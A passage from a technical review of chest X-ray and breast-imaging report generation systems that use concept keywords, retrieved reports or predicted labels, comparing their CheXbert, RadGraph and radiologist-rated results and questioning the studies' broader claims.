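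CheXbert doesn't record the side, size or position of a finding, so the sentence with the effusion on the wrong side would get a perfect score. RadGraph F1 is stricter. It extracts the clinical terms from the generated and reference reports, along with links such as the one between "effusion" and its location, then measures how much the two sets overlap.

Song, Subramanyam and colleagues (2024) give an example of the difference in *LaB-RAG*. A patient had a thin line running from the arm to a large vein near the heart, with its tip in the upper part of the vein. Their system reported a catheter inserted through the neck, with its tip in the lower part. CheXbert counts both as support devices, and the report had a perfect CheXbert F1 of 1.0 but a RadGraph F1 of 0.48.

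None of these scores accounts for findings that the radiologist saw but left out of the report. Studies also use language models, which are cheap, and radiologists to judge reports. Radiologists can check a report against the image, but they seldom have time to assess more than a few dozen.

### CEMRAG

The most direct test of concepts in report writing comes from Salmè, Siciliano and colleagues, who published their system, CEMRAG, in April 2026. It gives a language model the X-ray, five keywords and three earlier reports, in four steps:

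1. CXR-CLIP, a vision-language model whose two encoders trained together on chest X-rays and their reports, produces an embedding of the X-ray.
2. A method called SpLiCE approximates this embedding as a weighted sum of phrase embeddings. The vocabulary consists of the 200 most frequent two-word phrases in the training reports, such as "pleural effusion". The five phrases with the largest weights become the keywords.
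3. A search finds the three training X-rays whose embeddings are most similar and fetches their reports.
4. The language model receives the image features, the keywords and the three reports, with an instruction to give more weight to sentences that contain a keyword.

SpLiCE chooses the weights α by minimising ‖Cα − v‖² + 2λ∑α, where v is the image embedding, the columns of C are the phrase embeddings, and no weight may be negative. The first term is the squared error in approximating v by the weighted sum Cα, and the second penalises the use of many phrases. Suppose v is (0.96, 0.28), "focal consolidation" is (1, 0) and "pleural effusion" is (0, 1). With λ = 0.3, the best weights are 0.66 for consolidation and 0 for effusion, because including effusion would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty. Two phrases that mean nearly the same thing can both have a high cosine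 similarity to the image, but the weighted sum may need only one of them.

The keywords are often wrong. On average, 31.3% of them appeared in the radiologist's report, or between one and two of the five. This figure counts synonyms as errors, but it also counts negated findings as correct, such as "pleural effusion" when the report states that there is none. The vocabulary also includes phrases that aren't findings, such as "since prior", which nobody could check on a single X-ray, and "appropriate clinical", a fragment of the stock phrase "in the appropriate clinical setting".

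### Four prompts on the same X-rays

Salmè and colleagues compared four prompts: the image alone, the image with keywords, the image with retrieved reports, and the image with both. They tried them on LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, first as it was and then after fine-tuning it separately for each prompt. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR:

| Prompt | Micro-F1, no fine-tuning | RadGraph F1, no fine-tuning | Micro-F1, fine-tuned | RadGraph F1, fine-tuned |
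|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.255 | 0.052 | 0.470 | 0.174 |
| Image and keywords | 0.401 | 0.073 | 0.476 | 0.188 |
| Image and reports | 0.498 | 0.184 | 0.477 | 0.176 |
| Image, keywords and reports | 0.502 | 0.185 | 0.488 | 0.177 |

Without fine-tuning, keywords raised the micro-F1 by 0.146, and retrieved reports raised it by 0.243. Once the model had the reports, adding keywords raised it by only another 0.004. Neither that gain nor the difference in RadGraph F1 was statistically significant. The keywords significantly improved the macro-F1, from 0.314 to 0.319, so they may have helped a little with rarer conditions.

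After fine-tuning, the combined prompt had a significantly higher micro-F1 than each of the other three prompts, but it beat retrieval alone by only 0.011. Salmè and colleagues tested significance by resampling the test images, which doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, so fine-tuning again might change the size of the gap.

Keywords alone gave the best fine-tuned results on RadGraph F1, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, significantly better than the combined prompt on all three. A developer who cares about the location of findings would therefore do better to leave out the retrieved reports. The study compared each prompt only with the combined one, so the gain from 0.470 to 0.476 when keywords were added to the image was not tested for significance.

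The keywords helped a second model much more. This model was built by connecting CXR-CLIP's image encoder to Mistral-7B, a general language model without medical training. Fine-tuned on the image alone, it had a micro-F1 of 0.393. Adding keywords raised this to 0.486, and adding retrieved reports raised it to 0.477. Adding both gave 0.488, which was not significantly better than keywords alone.

On IU X-ray, a smaller archive from Indiana, the search for similar cases still used reports from MIMIC-CXR.

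| Prompt (LLaVA-Med) | Micro-F1, no fine-tuning | Micro-F1, fine-tuned | RadGraph F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.063 | 0.326 | 0.175 |
| Image and keywords | 0.122 | 0.336 | 0.178 |
| Image and reports | 0.377 | 0.468 | 0.249 |
| Image, keywords and reports | 0.387 | 0.501 | 0.252 |

Here the combined prompt had a significantly higher micro-F1 than every other prompt, with and without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, its RadGraph F1 was also higher than that of retrieval alone, but not significantly. Without fine-tuning, keywords alone lowered RadGraph F1 from 0.074 (image alone) to 0.064, because LLaVA-Med expanded each keyword into a long explanation.

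Adding keywords to retrieval helped most on five common chest findings, where the fine-tuned model's micro-F1 rose from 0.356 to 0.526. The test set had only about 330 X-rays, and these findings are fairly rare among the outpatients in this archive, so a few changed labels could account for much of the increase.

### Two patients

The reports show how keywords can help or mislead. Salmè and colleagues print all four versions of the report for a patient with a breathing tube, a stomach tube, a catheter in the right side of the neck, and an opacity in the right upper lung that suggested pneumonia. Given only the image, LLaVA-Med described abnormalities throughout both lungs and mentioned no tubes.

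The keywords for this patient were "pulmonary vascularity", "overt pulmonary", "right upper", "endotracheal tube" and "internal jugular". With these, the model correctly reported the breathing tube and the opacity, but it also reported "overt pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs), which was not in the radiologist's report. This error probably arose because radiologists often write "no overt pulmonary edema", and the keyword "overt pulmonary" omits the "no". A CBM's concept score, unlike these keywords, distinguishes a finding that is present from one that is absent.

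The model reported a nonexistent second catheter on the left when its prompt included retrieved reports but no keywords. The combined prompt removed that error. With either prompt, though, the model wrote that the breathing tube had been "slightly advanced". It had received only one X-ray and had no earlier image to compare, so it probably copied the remark from another patient's report.

In a second patient, the fine-tuned model with retrieved reports described the lungs as clear, although the radiologist had found opacities at both lung bases. The keywords included "lung base" and "volume low", and the combined prompt produced a report with low lung volumes and opacities in the right places. Concepts should help in this way, but two chosen examples can't show how often they do.

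### The claim about the trade-off

Salmè and colleagues' results support the claim that adding keywords to a report-writing model can improve its scores. They conclude that the results challenge the assumed trade-off between interpretability and performance, which is a broader claim than the results support.

The trade-off applies to strict CBMs, which discard whatever their concepts don't describe. CEMRAG's language model receives the full image features in every prompt, so extra keywords can reduce accuracy only by interfering with its use of the input. Testing the trade-off would require a fifth prompt, with the keywords but without the image features or the retrieved reports. The drop from the image-only score would measure how much accuracy is lost when the model writes a report from five keywords alone.

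The gain may also have little to do with concepts. LLaVA-Med has its own image encoder, and the keywords come from CXR-CLIP, which was trained on MIMIC-CXR. A model given keywords therefore benefits from a second, more specialised encoder. A fair baseline would give the language model CXR-CLIP's embedding directly, without concept names. If that helped as much as the keywords did, naming the concepts would have added nothing to accuracy.

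Results from the second model partly answer this objection. CXR-CLIP supplied both its image features and its keywords, so the rise from 0.393 to 0.486 can't come from an additional image encoder. Mistral-7B could probably use words more easily than image features that had passed through a single trained layer. This is a real advantage of concepts, though a better connection between the encoder and the language model might reduce it.

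The model doesn't have to use the keywords when it writes a report. Salmè and colleagues describe a case where it left out "vascular congestion", although the term was in both the keywords and the radiologist's report. In another case, the wrong keywords "monitoring support" and "moderate cardiomegaly" led it to report a stomach tube and an enlarged heart that weren't there. A fine-tuned model received three wrong keywords for one patient and ignored two of them. The keywords clearly influence some reports, but a doctor can't tell from the list which ones influenced a given report, so the list isn't a faithful explanation of it.

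The heatmaps that accompany the keywords have a similar weakness. They show which parts of the X-ray match a keyword according to LLaVA-Med's image encoder, but a different model, CXR-CLIP, selected the keyword. A heatmap could highlight the breathing tube correctly even if CXR-CLIP had selected "endotracheal tube" because of something else in the image.

A developer could measure how much a report depends on the keywords by substituting another patient's keywords and comparing the CheXbert labels of the two reports. If the new report includes the other patient's findings, the low precision of the keywords is a serious problem. The test takes little time, because producing a report from the image and keywords together takes 2.55 seconds, compared with 1.99 seconds from the image alone.

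### A writer that never receives the X-ray

LaB-RAG comes closer to a real bottleneck, because its language model works only from text. For each X-ray, 14 simple classifiers predict the CheXbert labels from a frozen image embedding. The system ranks earlier X-rays by similarity, keeps those whose labels match exactly, and retrieves the reports for the top five. Mistral-7B writes the new report from these five reports and the predicted labels. If the labels for the patient with the cough were "consolidation" and "pneumonia", all the retrieved reports would be for patients with exactly those two labels.

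Two patients with the same labels and the same five neighbours get identical reports. Any detail beyond the labels, such as where a catheter ends, has to come from another patient's report or be generated by the language model without evidence. That may be why the system described the wrong catheter in the earlier example. LaB-RAG isn't a strict CBM, because the search also uses the unnamed image embedding, so image information outside the labels can affect the output through the choice of reports.

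Song and colleagues found that LaB-RAG had a higher CheXbert F1 on the Findings section of MIMIC-CXR reports than three systems trained specifically to write reports from images. Its score was at least 11% higher than those of both CheXagent and ordinary retrieval without labels. Using the labels to filter the reports and listing them in the prompt improved the score by similar amounts, and the two gains were additive. But LaB-RAG had a lower RadGraph F1 than the trained systems.

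This pattern probably reflects the choice of concepts. LaB-RAG learns CheXbert's 14 labels and uses them for retrieval and in the prompt, so it should do well when scored on the same labels. RadGraph also covers location and detail, which the labels don't contain, so it gives a better idea of what the 14 concepts leave out.

Song and colleagues also replaced the predicted labels with labels from the radiologist's own report. Scores rose on every measure, so better classifiers would produce better reports. But even with labels that matched the reference, the CheXbert F1 was not perfect. Song and colleagues suggest that the language model sometimes ignored the labels, as happened with CEMRAG's keywords, or that CheXbert itself made mistakes.

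### Narratives that explain a diagnosis

MedCBR writes explanations of breast images. Its language model receives the predicted diagnosis, a probability for each concept and a summary of the BI-RADS guideline. It explains what each concept implies, assigns a BI-RADS category and recommends a follow-up. The diagnosis comes directly from the image, and the language model is prompted to assume it is correct. The explanation therefore justifies a diagnosis already made, and can't show how the system reached it.

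Harmanani and colleagues had a radiologist score 20 randomly chosen cases in three ways. The first score is the share of concepts that the narrative interprets correctly. The second measures how well the narrative combines the concepts, with full marks for no contradictions and a quarter of the marks for several. The third rates the BI-RADS category, with 0.8 for a wrong category that still correctly indicates benign or malignant. The table shows the ultrasound results and each model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected.

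| Model | Interpretation | Combination | Category | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, image and guideline | 100% | 100% | 99% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, image and guideline | 100% | 100% | 98% | 30.0% |
| Predicted concepts, no guideline | 98.4% | 86.3% | 73% | 82.5% |
| MedCBR, predicted concepts and guideline | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86% | 82.5% |

MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5VL-7B wrote almost perfect narratives but missed about two-thirds of the cancers. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that such models choose whichever concepts give the simplest explanation, whether or not the image supports them. The rubric mostly measures how well a narrative applies the guideline, so it can't show whether the narrative describes the patient accurately. Adding the guideline to the predicted concepts raised the category score from 73% to 86%, which is promising but based on very few cases.

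MedCBR also detected fewer cancers than the radiologists it was compared with (82.5% against 93.9%), though it raised fewer false alarms. A convincing narrative attached to a missed cancer could harm the patient, and Harmanani and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust such text too much.

In the bird experiments, the language model's narrative sometimes contradicted the prediction, even though the prompt told the model to assume the prediction was right. When the system mistook a winter wren for a house wren, the narrative described the detected hooked bill and red underparts as conflicting with the field guide. A medical version could ask the model for such conflicts instead of telling it to assume the diagnosis is right.

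### Agent systems without a concept bottleneck

Dividing the work among agents can improve scores without any concept layer. Yi and colleagues compared their five agents with LLaVA-Med working alone, using 590 IU X-rays. The agents scored higher on BLEU (0.047 versus 0.004) and ROUGE-L (0.247 versus 0.154). Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, also rated the reports from 1 to 10. The agents' reports received 8.26 for diagnostic accuracy and LLaVA-Med's received 7.78, but LLaVA-Med's were rated slightly higher for consistency with the original report (6.94 versus 6.74).

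This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the agents from that of retrieval, because the agents worked from five similar reports and LLaVA-Med had none. In the CEMRAG study, three retrieved reports alone raised LLaVA-Med's micro-F1 on the same archive from 0.063 to 0.377, so retrieval could explain much of the improvement. Yi and colleagues leave testing each agent's contribution to future work.

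The judge also seems far too lenient. It gave LLaVA-Med almost 8 out of 10 for diagnosis, yet the model's reports hardly ever named the right conditions (micro-F1 of 0.063). The two studies used different prompts and test images, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

*CogRad*, from July 2026, describes a system that uses something like concepts. Its first agent predicts a score for each of 14 diseases, and each score controls how strongly a corresponding signal reaches the language model. A low score almost removes the signal. The language model also receives the image features, so the disease scores guide the report without limiting it.

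CogRad shows that word overlap can be misleading. On CheXpert Plus, a large archive from Stanford, its BLEU-4 was 0.316, almost three times that of the best comparison system (0.109). But its CheXbert F1 was 0.330 and its RadGraph F1 was 0.162. Of the conditions and devices it mentioned, 44% were not in the radiologist's report, and it omitted 41% of those that were.

Removing the training signal for the disease scores lowered BLEU-4 from 0.316 to 0.312 on CheXpert Plus and from 0.201 to 0.189 on IU X-ray. These comparisons use only word-based scores, so they don't show whether predicting diseases first makes the reports more clinically accurate.

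The high rate of unsupported findings is surprising in a system with an agent that checks every sentence. One possible reason is that the training formula rewards this agent for giving a score near 0.9 to every word of the radiologists' reports and includes no false sentences for contrast. The agent could satisfy that part of the formula by scoring everything 0.9. Training it on reports with inserted errors, such as a swapped side or an invented effusion, would reward it for telling true sentences from false ones.

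### Looking for concepts inside a trained writer

A developer can also search for concepts in a report-writing model that is already trained by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each of the model's internal embeddings as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a list of thousands. Unlike SpLiCE, which starts from phrases and looks for them in the embedding, a sparse autoencoder finds directions that someone then has to name, as with the visual patterns De Santis and colleagues extracted.

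The method doesn't change the report writer, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Unlike a list of keywords in the prompt, the directions are part of the model's own calculation, which lets a developer test whether a sentence depends on one of them. For example, a developer can set a direction named "pacemaker" to zero and generate the report again. If the sentence about the pacemaker disappears and the rest stays the same, the sentence depended on that direction. If it remains, the model has the information elsewhere, perhaps in the part of the embedding that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The names need the same checks as those in a CBM, since a direction called "pleural effusion" might respond to chest drains.

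### The distance from a radiologist's report

None of the systems tested here is close to matching radiologists' reports. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, no system scored above 0.25 on RadGraph F1, not even those trained end to end on images and reports. Song and colleagues cite earlier work with radiologists in which this score corresponds to about three major errors per report.

| System and test images | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | RadGraph F1 |
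|---|---|---|
| CEMRAG, fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | 0.488 | 0.177 |
| CEMRAG, fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, IU X-ray | 0.501 | 0.252 |
| CogRad, CheXpert Plus | 0.330 | 0.162 |
| CogRad, IU X-ray | 0.287 | 0.316 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the test images and scoring methods differ. IU X-ray reports are also shorter and more uniform, so they are easier to match. But the gains from concepts are small on this scale. Adding keywords to retrieval raised CEMRAG's fine-tuned RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR by 0.001.

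The language models in these studies are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might follow correct keywords more reliably, but it might also write better reports without them. Developers therefore need to repeat the comparison with the model they intend to use, and have radiologists count the clinically important errors in the reports from each prompt.
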